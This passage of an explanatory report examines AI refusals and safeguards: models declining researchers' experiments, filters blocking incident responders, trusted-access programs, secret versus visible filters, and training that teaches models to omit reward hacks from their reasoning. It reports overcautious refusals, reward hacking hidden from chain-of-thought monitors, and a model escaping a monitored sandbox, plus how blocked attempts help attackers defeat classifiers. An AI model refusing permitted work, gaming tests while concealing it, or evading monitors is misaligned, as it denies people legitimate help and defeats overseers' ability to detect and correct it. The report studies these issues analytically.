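| Measure emotional instability after repeated failure | High | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Provoke distress, which "might inform some future research" | Medium | 15% | 0% | 18% |
| Falsely promise a model a donation to charity | Medium | 11% | 87% | 9% |
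| Provoke distress, with no purpose given | Low | 17% | 1% | 13% |
| Provoke distress, explicitly not for research | Low | 51% | 7% | 55% |
| Search for the inputs a model dislikes most | Low | 26% | 8% | 3% |
| Train a model to report contentment or deny noticing changes to its internal state | Low | 100% | 2% | 34% |

The other two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, refused at most 10% of requests for any experiment. None of the five models refused the two high-cost requests more than 1% of the time.

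This is encouraging, but Cassel and colleagues, who work at Anthropic or in its fellowship program, assigned the costs themselves, and other researchers might rank the experiments differently. They put the last experiment, which Opus 4.8 declined every time, in the low-cost group because a model trained to hide its internal states would be harder to oversee. They agree that the request is harmful, but add that it could be dangerous if models generally refused to train other models in ways they disagreed with. The study also used single requests with little explanation, so it does not show whether more explanation would change a model's decision.

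The three requests to provoke distress differ only in a sentence about their purpose. Opus 4.8 declined 15% of the time when the user said the results might inform research and 51% of the time when the user said they were not for research. The opposite happened to the students who said they were authorized. In both cases the model had only the user's word, so its decision could depend on an unchecked claim.

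A filter also interfered with the study itself. Cassel and colleagues had two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, judge the results. When the two disagreed about refusals or expressions of concern, a manual check showed that Fable was usually more accurate. But Fable's safety classifier blocked about a third of the material from the experiment on inputs that models dislike, so the researchers used Opus's judgments for some of the study's most disturbing content.

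### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that had escaped from an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 of their actions, far too many for its staff to read quickly, so it decided to have AI models reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials, and separate real damage from decoy activity.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to do the analysis with leading commercial models, which run on their developers' computers. The staff had to submit large quantities of real attack commands and malicious code, and the developers' filters blocked the requests. Hugging Face wrote that the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It did not name the models in its disclosure or say whether classifiers or the models' own refusals were responsible.

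The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where no outside company can block a request. Running the model on Hugging Face's own computers also kept the attack data, including the stolen credentials, inside the company. Hugging Face says AI analysis let the company do in hours what would usually take days.

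Blocking Hugging Face's requests may not count as an error by the developers' measures. The attack commands were real, so someone labeling a sample of blocked requests by content would probably mark these as correctly blocked. The developer could then improve both recall and precision on such a sample and still block the next investigator. A reviewer would have to know who sent the requests and why to count these blocks as errors.

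*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's lead official on AI, as saying after the incident that there was "no reason" to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without difficulty. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that a company under attack cannot have its tools refuse to examine malicious code or have its account flagged. Delangue has a commercial interest in the question because Hugging Face's business is built around open models.

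Hugging Face is more cautious in its own disclosure. It says that the experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, which run on a developer's computers, and that it was passing its feedback to the developers. This caution is reasonable, because one blocked investigation doesn't show how many attacks the same filters prevented. The company also advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack. But attackers can download GLM-5.2 too, so a filter on a commercial model protects the public mainly to the extent that the model can do things open-weight models cannot.

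Few organizations could have changed models as easily as Hugging Face. In *The safety penalty*, written for the security company Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) points out that hosting open-weight models is Hugging Face's business, while most security teams lack the expertise to replace a model during a crisis. Bianco says the switch delayed the response, but Hugging Face has not said by how much.

### Trusted access programs

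Developers mainly address this problem by verifying users' identities. OpenAI began its trusted access program for security work in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. In April it announced that it was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

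By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both offered several levels of access:

| Level | Who can apply | Examples of work covered | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Incident response, malware analysis | Two days |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized break-in tests, writing attack code | Two weeks, currently longer |
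| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organizations | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids | None |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals, businesses and governments | Incident response, malware analysis | None stated |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Businesses | Advanced security assessments, vulnerability research | None stated |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires applicants to describe their work and provide a government photo ID, and may require a live selfie. Organizations must also provide their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, an organization must confirm that it runs background checks and supply evidence of its expertise, such as professional certifications, published research or a redacted test report. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access.

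Security requirements will also become stricter from December 15, 2026, when organizations with Defense Access will need phishing-resistant login and can no longer use long-lived access keys. These rules make it harder for an intruder to steal an account with weaker filters, but they add work for small teams.

OpenAI asks applicants about their organization, its security capabilities and the defensive work they want to do, and may ask for further proof of identity. Even approved users keep the standard filter until they switch Daybreak on. Approval for Daybreak Blue does not relax the filter on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model. Relaxing that filter requires Daybreak Red, which individuals cannot apply for, so an independent researcher with Blue will normally still face the standard filter on Astra. Anthropic, by contrast, lets individuals with Defense Access use its Mythos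 models with relaxed cyber filters.

A company that waits until it is under attack to apply for an exception may get its answer too late. Anthropic's two-day target for answering is short for a background check, but the Hugging Face intrusion lasted only about four days. Rob Lee, a former chief of research at the security training organization SANS who co-wrote a review of the incident, says a company's fallback should be a tested model, not an exception process.

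Many companies hire a specialist firm after a break-in, but these firms face an extra step because Anthropic's approval normally covers only work on an organization's own systems. A firm that wants to use Claude for its clients must join the program, then apply separately for each service it offers, which takes about another week. OpenAI limits Daybreak to internal work and refers companies with customer-facing services to a separate partner program.

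Some developers find the approval process insulting. ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a November blog post by a software engineer, describes how Claude Code found a security flaw in the author's own product, and how a filter then stopped it while it was fixing the flaw. The author complains about waiting several business days for approval, handing over a passport or ID card, and losing any exemption from data retention. The author eventually confirmed and fixed the flaw with another model, the open-weight GLM 5.3.

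Anthropic's terms support only part of this complaint. They do require ID, although Anthropic says an outside company, Persona, holds the images and Anthropic staff look at them only when necessary, such as to review an appeal. The two-day target is shorter than the post implies. Anthropic requires data retention by default, but organizations already exempt from this for its Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption for internal work. The post's main objection is still valid, because someone fixing a flaw in their own product has to ask permission and may not get it.

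Both companies warn that even approved users may still meet refusals. Anthropic's program relaxes only its cyber filters, so it would not help someone investigating a biology block. It also offers nothing specific to researchers whose requests a model declines because it objects to their study. Developers can give selected testers a helpful-only model, one without refusal training, but the security programs do not guarantee access to one.

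When investigators give up on a commercial model and switch to an open-weight one, the commercial developer may have a record of the blocked request, but it will not see the completed analysis that could have shown the request was legitimate. Bianco advises security teams to track how often models refuse them. If teams also recorded the task and shared the results, developers could learn which kinds of investigation their filters obstruct, including cases their own reviewers would have marked as correct blocks.

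## Whether keeping a filter's rules and decisions secret makes it safer

Users can report a mistaken block only if they know a filter acted, and a reviewer needs the filter's rules to judge whether the user is right. Developers keep some of this information secret because attackers could use it too. Critics call that security through obscurity, which means relying on attackers not knowing how a protection works.

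A developer can publish a filter's rules without publishing the classifier that applies them, and can tell users that the filter blocked a request without telling them why. The case for secrecy is much stronger for some of these details than for others.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed the qualities an army should demand of a cipher in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883). The most famous is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Kerckhoffs also wanted a key that the correspondents could change whenever they liked. Many people have to know how an army's cipher works, so the enemy will eventually capture one of them or a copy of the instructions. If the key is the only secret, the army can recover by choosing a new one.

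Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used the same assumption in his mathematical treatment of ciphers, *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He treated a cipher as a set of transformations of a message, with the key selecting one of them. He assumed that the enemy knows the whole set and how likely each key is, but not which key the correspondents chose. Shannon thought this assumption was pessimistic and therefore safe, and also realistic in the long run, because people who use a system should expect someone to discover how it works.

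When only a cipher's key is secret, outsiders can look for mistakes in everything else. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and with a good cipher, an attacker who guesses wrong rules out only one of them, so the designers lose almost nothing by publishing the method. The US government chose its current encryption standard, AES, through an open competition in which rival teams tried to break one another's designs.

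### What could serve as a classifier's key

Kerckhoffs's principle allows secrets as long as they are easy to replace. No part of a learned classifier quite fits that description.

The closest thing a filter has to a cipher key is its classifier's weights, the numbers the classifier learned in training. A developer can keep them secret and replace them by retraining, but this takes time. In June 2026, 18 days passed between the US government's order on Fable 5 and the lifting of the controls, which came after Anthropic had trained a new cyber classifier. Changing a cipher key also makes everything an attacker learned about the old key useless, whereas a retrained classifier will probably share some of its predecessor's blind spots, so old attacks may still work.

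Attackers can get past a classifier without knowing its weights if they find one harmful request that it scores as harmless. They may learn from a failed attempt whether they are getting closer.

The developer can change the classifier's threshold much faster, but this mainly trades misses against false positives. The developer could also choose at random among several classifiers, so that an attacker would not know which one will check a request. That is more like a key, but it helps only if the classifiers fail on different material.

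Written rules are a particularly poor secret to rely on for security. If a rule about dangerous biology leaks, the developer cannot just replace it, because the same biology is still dangerous. But a published rule that reveals what the developer wants to block does not show attackers where the classifier fails to block it, which is what they need to know. This is why Anthropic can publish a list of the cyber uses it intends to block without helping attackers much. A very detailed rulebook could be riskier, since its examples might point readers toward dangerous methods.

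The part of a modern filter that works most like a key is a verified account in a trusted access program, which is separate from the classifier. The developer can issue, cancel and replace accounts without retraining anything, and can publish the program's rules without giving anyone an account.

### When secrecy helps

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), Peter Swire, a law professor and former White House privacy official, tried to explain why cryptographers distrust secrecy while armies depend on it. He distinguished the help disclosure gives attackers from the help it gives defenders. An army that announces where its troops are gives the enemy valuable information and gets little in return. Programmers who publish their code may tell attackers little they couldn't find out themselves, and other programmers may send back fixes.

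How much secrecy protects a defense depends largely on how often people attack it, how much they learn each time, and whether they tell one another. A pit hidden under leaves may well stop the first intruder, but the leaves won't fool anyone who has heard about the pit. Swire argued that secrecy generally does little to protect firewalls, mass-market software and encryption, because attackers can easily try many times and share what they find.

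A secret feature of a defense can lose its value sooner when attacks are frequent and attackers share what they find. Suppose each attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the feature. With ten attacks a year, the secret will last 1,000 years on average, but with 1,000 attacks a day it will last ten days. If those 1,000 daily attacks come from 1,000 people who each try once a day and keep their discoveries to themselves, each person will need about 27 years on average to find it.

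Attackers also progress much faster if they can learn from failure. Someone trying to guess a secret number between one and a million needs about 500,000 guesses on average if the only response is "wrong". If the response is "too high" or "too low", 20 guesses are enough.

AI filters face many attacks and respond within seconds, and some attackers publish their methods, so by Swire's reasoning, secrets about how these filters work should not last long. But Swire also considered how easily defenders can change a defense. AI companies run their filters on their own computers and can update them for everyone at once, so a secret may have to last only until the next update. This is a good reason to withhold the details of a newly discovered bypass while the developer repairs it, but a much weaker reason to hide permanently what the filter is meant to block.

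Disclosure also helps defenders less with a commercial AI filter than with open-source software, where someone who finds a fault can write the repair. Someone who finds a fault in Fable 5's filter can only tell Anthropic and hope that the company acts.

### Secret web blocklists

In the 1990s and 2000s, schools, libraries and some governments used web filters with secret lists of blocked addresses. Software companies encrypted their lists, partly so that competitors could not copy them. Governments that blocked child abuse material had a stronger reason for secrecy, because a public list could help people find the material.

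Outsiders could test these filters by trying one address after another. Ben Edelman, then a researcher at Harvard, did this with several commercial filters for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and found more than 6,000 web pages that the filters appeared to have blocked wrongly. But testers can find mistakes this way only among the addresses they think to try. Edelman therefore wanted to decrypt the full block list of N2H2, a Seattle company whose filter many schools used, and to publish both the list and the decryption software.

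N2H2's license prohibited reverse engineering. In 2002 Edelman and the ACLU asked a federal court to declare that his plan to reverse engineer the company's block list was lawful. The judge dismissed *Edelman v. N2H2* in April 2003, finding that Edelman had no legal interest strong enough to outweigh the company's right to protect its property. The decision did not depend on whether the list was accurate.

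Edelman faced this risk even though US copyright law already had an exemption for reading filter lists. The law generally forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, but the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. In 2000 the Librarian exempted people who broke a lock to read a list of blocked websites. In 2003 the Librarian renewed the exemption but narrowed it to exclude lists used only against spam or malicious software. The exemption did not allow anyone to distribute tools for breaking the locks, and it did not override a license.

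The exemption ended in 2006. Its supporters argued that it had done no harm and that filters were becoming more common, but they offered no new evidence that anyone needed it, and the Copyright Office requires a fresh case every three years. Researchers had had six years in which to read the lists under the exemption, so its loss says more about how little they used it than about any danger. (In 2024, other researchers petitioned for an exemption covering AI research.)

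Finnish police gave internet providers a secret list of foreign websites they believed contained child abuse material. Matti Nikki, a programmer who opposed the system, found more than 1,000 blocked addresses and published them. By Nikki's account, most led to legal adult pornography. In February 2008 the police added Nikki's website to the list, so customers of participating providers could no longer read the evidence there that the list contained errors.

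The police's argument was serious, because Nikki's website linked to the blocked pages, some of which did contain abuse images. Finland's Supreme Administrative Court ruled in their favor in 2013. Nikki could have described the errors without linking to the pages, but then readers could not have checked the claim.

In March 2009 WikiLeaks published what it said was the blocklist of Australia's communications regulator. The regulator supplied its list to makers of optional home filters, and the government planned to make internet providers block the listed addresses for everyone. The leaked list had roughly 2,400 entries, more than twice as many as the regulator said its list had. The communications minister, Stephen Conroy, denied that it was the official list but conceded that some addresses matched. WikiLeaks soon published a second version that was closer to the official list.

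According to press reports, about half of the addresses on the first leaked list had nothing to do with child abuse. They included poker sites, ordinary pornography, pages about euthanasia and a Queensland dentist's website. Some of these entries reflected the regulator's policy of also listing other kinds of prohibited content, but the dentist's site was listed by mistake. Intruders had once put pornographic material on it, and the dentist had long since removed the material and changed web hosts. Without the leak, the public would have had trouble discovering either the mistake or how broad the policy was.

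Conroy warned that publishing the list was irresponsible and could help people find abuse material. The risk is plausible, but officials in Australia and Finland cited it without documenting a case in which someone had used a published list to find such material. Such cases would be hard to detect, so the lack of evidence does not prove publication was harmless. The errors in the lists, by contrast, were easy to confirm once people could see the entries.

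A blocklist is also more dangerous to publish than most rules for an AI filter, because each entry leads directly to the forbidden material. But the dentist only needed to be told that the site was on the list, not to see the whole list.

### Claude Fable 5's silent safeguard

In June 2026 Anthropic released an AI model with a silent safeguard, a filter that changes or weakens the model's answers without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed that the safeguard existed but would not tell users when it was active.

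When Fable 5 came out on June 9, Anthropic's launch post said the model would fall back to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 on subjects including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), a post written the next day, quotes the company's promise that "users will be informed whenever this occurs."

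Another restricted subject, "frontier LLM development" (work on the most advanced language models), appeared only in the system card, a 319-page document about the model's safety and abilities. Anthropic's examples were systems for a model's initial training, systems for training across many computers, and AI chip design. When the safeguard detected such a request, Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively.

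| | Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation | Frontier LLM development, at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Model that answered | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5, with weakened abilities |
| Notice to the user | Yes | No |
| Where Anthropic announced it | Launch post and system card | System card only |

The original card, which Willison (2026) quotes in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, lists several ways to weaken an answer. Anthropic could change the user's prompt before the model read it. It could use steering vectors, which push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction. It could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behavior by training relatively few weights.

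Anthropic gave two reasons for restricting this work. It feared that Fable 5 would speed up other companies' development of powerful models without adequate protections. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models, but it expected the worst offenders to ignore those terms.

The company estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Early criticism sometimes confused these two shares. For example, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) gave 0.03% as the share of developers affected.

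A small share of traffic can be a large share of one customer's work. Suppose all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organizations, and those organizations sent 0.1% of the traffic. The safeguard would then have weakened 0.03% ÷ 0.1% = 30% of their requests. If they were heavy users who sent 3% of the traffic, it would have weakened 1% of their requests. Anthropic's estimate was also a flag rate, so it did not measure how many of the affected requests actually concerned frontier models.

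Researchers objected within hours. Many disliked the restriction itself, especially since Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own AI research. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, told followers this would increase the imbalance of power. Others objected mainly to the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier as it did for other subjects. He considered the visible filters frustrating but within the company's rights.

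Anthropic reversed the policy late on June 10, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. It kept the restriction but promised to make it visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers who connected their own software to the model would receive a reason for each refusal. "We made the wrong tradeoff", the company said in an apology to the press.

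By June 11 Anthropic had also replaced the relevant description in its *System Card* (2026). A changelog in the card records the switch to visible fallbacks, but to read the old description, anyone investigating a strange answer from June 9 needs a copy of the original card or one of the posts that quoted it.

### What a visible block tells an attacker

Anthropic's reason for the silent design was security. Users can probe visible safeguards, which therefore "have to be robust", it said in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). An attacker who is blocked learns that the attempt failed, and an automated program can use thousands of such results to guide its next attempts. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* cites research in which the UK AI Security Institute used this kind of feedback to defeat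 Anthropic's classifiers.

Silence makes that feedback much more expensive. Suppose a model completes 80% of a certain kind of task normally and 60% when a silent safeguard is active. One failure tells an attacker almost nothing, because the model fails a fifth of the time anyway. The number of tasks needed in each condition to detect the difference reliably is approximately

n = 7.85 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 79

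The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. An attacker would need nearly 160 results to learn what they could learn from one result with a visible notice. This is a serious obstacle for an automated search that depends on thousands of signals.

Secrecy is a much smaller obstacle for a rival AI company that only wants to know whether Anthropic is weakening its answers. The company can run a few hundred tests and, once it knows, switch to another model. A commenter on the same post argued that Chinese developers would soon learn to recognize the weakened answers and treat them like refusals. Another commenter doubted this, because a company that has never seen Fable 5 at full strength has nothing to compare them with. This is a fair objection, but the comparison is even harder for an ordinary user with one disappointing answer. A silent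 safeguard is therefore hardest to detect for people with few resources, who were not the people Anthropic was worried about.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* notes, without explaining why, that Anthropic did not use silent safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. This seems odd if they are so useful, because a successful attack in those fields could do more immediate damage. But silent safeguards could also be dangerous for defenders. If a hospital's security team asks a model to look for weaknesses and receives a deliberately poor answer, it may conclude that its systems are safe, whereas if it saw a block, it would know that it still had to do the work.

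Anthropic said it wanted to release Fable 5 quickly, and making a visible safeguard robust takes time. It thought it could target an invisible one more narrowly and ship it with very few false positives. The company was therefore relying partly on secrecy instead of robustness, which Kerckhoffs advised against. This might have worked for a while, but attackers had known since the first day that the safeguard existed.

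Telling users that a filter acted is enough to let them report a mistake, and it helps attackers less than revealing the classifier's score would. Developers can also look for accounts that probe a filter repeatedly, since a long automated search shows up in their records.

CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how a block by a filter meant to stop attackers can alert defenders to a security problem. An attacker who sees the same block might also learn of the problem, so in cybersecurity the feedback argument has some merit even when nobody is trying to defeat the filter.

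### What users and reviewers lose

Users can't report a silent safeguard's false positives to the developer because they don't know that a filter acted. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* argues that complaints about visible blocks had helped Anthropic make its classifiers more precise, and that with silent ones the company would lose both this information and much of its incentive to improve. Users might notice the model getting worse at some task, but they couldn't tell whether Anthropic had widened the safeguard or the model had changed for another reason.

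After the reversal, one commenter described asking Fable 5 to check and correct possibly faulty mathematics in a machine learning paper, a request that fell back to Opus 4.8. The answer was good enough that the commenter would not have noticed the change without the notice. This may have been a false positive, and the commenter could report it only because Anthropic had made the fallback visible.

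Visible errors can also disappear quickly. Understanding AI found that the question "What is protein?" triggered Fable 5's biology filter on June 10, but soon afterward the model answered it normally. That complaint may not have caused the change. When Anthropic rewrote its biology rules more thoroughly later in the summer, it asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on them. Outsiders can give much better advice about a filter when they have seen what it blocks.

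Researchers who measure a model's abilities also need to know when a filter acts. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical computing tasks, the unrestricted Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, although they are the same underlying model. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 triggered a safety refusal in 20.9% of its attempts and that Opus 4.8 then finished the task. Because the fallbacks were visible, readers can see that filters probably account for much of the gap. An outside tester could easily mistake the effect of a silent safeguard for a weakness in the model.

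Because Anthropic's staff knew when the silent safeguard was active during development, they could tell that early prototypes caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning and signs of distress. The released version did not increase those signs. If similar failures had appeared after release, users would have had no reason to connect them with the safeguard.

The secrecy also affected people the safeguard never acted on. Ready, who had trained custom AI models for a small travel app, said that after a bad answer there would be no way to tell whether the model was confused, the problem was impossible, or a hidden policy had changed the answer.

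For most users, the hidden policy would rarely have been the cause. Suppose 5% of Fable 5's answers are bad for ordinary reasons, and that every weakened answer is bad too. If the safeguard affects 0.03% of requests, it is responsible for

0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 5) ≈ 0.6%

of the bad answers, or about one in 170. But in an organization where it weakens 30% of requests, it is responsible for about 90% of them. Developers who work on AI often could not tell which of these situations was theirs. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reports that many AI safety researchers, whose work can resemble frontier development, hesitated to use Fable 5 at all.

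This is a large drawback for a safeguard meant to affect very few people. thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the silence a serious mistake that Anthropic fixed within 48 hours. Lambert welcomed the correction but thought it did not fully restore the trust Anthropic had lost.

### The visible replacement and Fable 5.2

Making the safeguard visible also had a drawback, because a filter that attackers can probe needs a wider safety margin. An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. Anthropic likewise wrote in the revised system card that it had put robustness and broad coverage first to launch sooner, and would improve precision afterward.

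The silent version may therefore have interfered with fewer harmless requests. Suppose that, in a million requests, it would wrongly weaken 100 and the visible version would wrongly block 1,000. But if one in 20 users affected by the visible version complains, the developer gets 50 examples to help correct it, while the silent version produces none. Users of the visible version can also take their work to another model immediately. Anthropic did not say how large it expected the increase to be, so nobody outside the company can make this comparison with real figures.

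By late 2026 it was unclear whether the restriction on frontier AI development was still in force. The introduction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, has no section like the one that described the safeguard on Fable 5. It mentions additional protections in "high-risk, dual-use domains" and gives biology and cybersecurity as examples. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also describes the newest model's safeguards as covering cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic may have dropped the restriction, or just left it out of these short descriptions. If the restriction remains and Anthropic has kept its June promise, users who trigger it will receive a notice.

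## How penalties in training can make a model stop reporting its shortcuts

Penalties in training can also hide a model's behavior from its developer. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating or sabotage. If training penalizes a model for writing about a shortcut, the model may keep taking the shortcut but leave it out of its reasoning.

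### Why overseers read a model's reasoning

Before it answers, a reasoning model writes a chain of thought, a text in which it plans, tries out ideas and corrects mistakes. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why this text can be informative. On hard tasks, models need it because today's models can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row internally, and for anything longer they must write down intermediate results and read them back. On easier tasks, they often don't need it but tend to write out their thinking anyway.

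Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the results, and the training process makes whatever led to high scores more likely. If the grader sees only the final result, training favors reasoning that helps produce a good result, even if that reasoning contains things the grader would punish in an answer. Models have written "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning while misbehaving.

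A model's actions alone may reveal much less. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can do. A monitor checked the models' actions but not their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts at the weakest sandbox, compared with under 15% for earlier models, according to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. When those runs are included, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs.

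### When silence is cheaper than honesty

Suppose a developer trains a model on programming tasks and uses automatic tests to check its work. The model can solve the problem or take a shortcut that makes the tests pass without solving it. Researchers call this kind of shortcut reward hacking. The developer notices that the model often describes the shortcut in its reasoning, and starts penalizing the model each time it does so.

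*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* divides the total reward in such a case into a part that depends only on the final output and a part that depends only on the text of the reasoning. Say that passing the tests earns 1 point and mentioning a shortcut costs 0.8. The model passes 40% of the time if it works honestly and 90% of the time if it plans a shortcut in writing. If it takes the shortcut without writing the plan down, it makes a few more mistakes and passes 80% of the time. The average rewards are then:

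| What the model does | Reward for output | Reward for reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by not mentioning it. It earned 0.9 before the penalty. Now it would earn 0.4 if it gave up the shortcut and 0.8 if it kept using the shortcut without mentioning it, so training will favor silence.

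The developer may also catch some silent shortcuts by another route, such as reading the finished program. Let h be the pass rate for honest work, s the pass rate for an openly planned shortcut, c the drop in that rate when the model leaves the plan unwritten, P the penalty, and d the chance that the developer catches a silent shortcut and applies the same penalty. Silence pays better than honesty if

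s − c − d × P > h

or, rearranged,

c + d × P < s − h

In the example, this means 0.1 + 0.8d < 0.5, so the model does better by staying silent unless the developer catches at least half of the silent shortcuts. If the developer checks only the reasoning, d is zero and the comparison no longer depends on the size of the penalty. A harsher penalty on mentioning shortcuts then does not make honesty a better option than silence.

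The penalty can still work where the model needs to write its plan down. If leaving the plan out lowered the pass rate by 0.6 instead of 0.1, a shortcut with no written plan would earn 0.3, less than honest work. Overseers can therefore expect the reasoning to stay most informative under a penalty on tasks that are too hard for the model to do without writing out its steps.

A model can learn to stop reporting its shortcuts without intending to deceive anyone. A model that takes a shortcut thousands of times in training will occasionally fail to mention it. Those attempts score higher because they avoid the penalty, so training reinforces them.

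### Google's accident with Gemini

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that gives these percentages. The 61% is a relative fall in the use of those terms, not in the number of shortcuts the model mentioned. The 11.2% and 36.4% are shares of all the reward hacks that Google identified, at the start and end of training. The passage also reports that features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common.

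If those features track the number of shortcuts, the three figures can be combined. For every 100 shortcuts at the start of training, the results would be:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

Silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while shortcuts that the model mentioned fell by about a tenth. Shortcut-related vocabulary fell much more, by 61%, perhaps because the model wrote less about each shortcut or stopped discussing ones it considered and rejected. An overseer who tracked only this vocabulary would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably risen by a quarter.

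In a similar run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant after Google hid the model's thoughts. This comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the 26% rise in shortcuts, since models often find more shortcuts as training goes on, regardless of the penalty.

The run was small and was not part of any production model, so the figures do not describe Gemini 4 Argon. The silent share may also be too low, because Google could count a silent shortcut only if it recognized the shortcut from the solution. A shortcut that left no sign in the solution or the reasoning would be missing from both columns of the table.

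### The 2025 experiments and later accidents

OpenAI researchers had produced a similar effect on purpose. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues studied AI agents that sometimes cheated by ending a program's tests early, so that the tests appeared to pass. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), a monitor that saw only an agent's actions caught 60% of these cases, and one that also read the reasoning caught 95%.

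The researchers then trained a different agent with a penalty for revealing such tricks in its reasoning. The agent cheated less but did not stop, and its reasoning no longer mentioned cheating. The penalty therefore removed the overseers' best evidence of the cheating that remained. A monitor reading this agent's reasoning would have had little more evidence than one that saw only its actions.

Since then, developers have repeatedly applied this kind of pressure by mistake. OpenAI found that it had let graders see the reasoning of some models during training, though not GPT-5.5. Its report on the incidents, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026), found no clear decline in monitors' ability to catch misbehavior by reading the reasoning. OpenAI could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects that enough pressure would weaken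 that ability.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, reviewed this evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Redwood agreed that OpenAI had ruled out a huge and easily measured effect. But it argued that the graders' access to the reasoning could have seriously damaged the models' monitorability even if it changed the graders' scores too slightly for OpenAI's methods to detect.

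That objection is hard to answer because an investigator cannot find what the reasoning omits by reading it. They need another way to find the shortcuts, just as measuring a filter's recall requires checking the traffic it passed. Google could see the effect because the solutions themselves contained signs of hacking.

Anthropic has accidentally trained against its models' written reasoning more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that Anthropic's staff might miss how the affected models game their tests. They might also see bad behavior and wrongly judge it unintentional because the reasoning looked innocent. If Anthropic used text from these models to start training later ones, the innocent-looking reasoning could partly carry over. The review adds that Anthropic's risk report relied little on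 reading the models' reasoning, so these lapses don't necessarily mean the company is equally careless about the protections it does rely on.

### Omissions without a penalty

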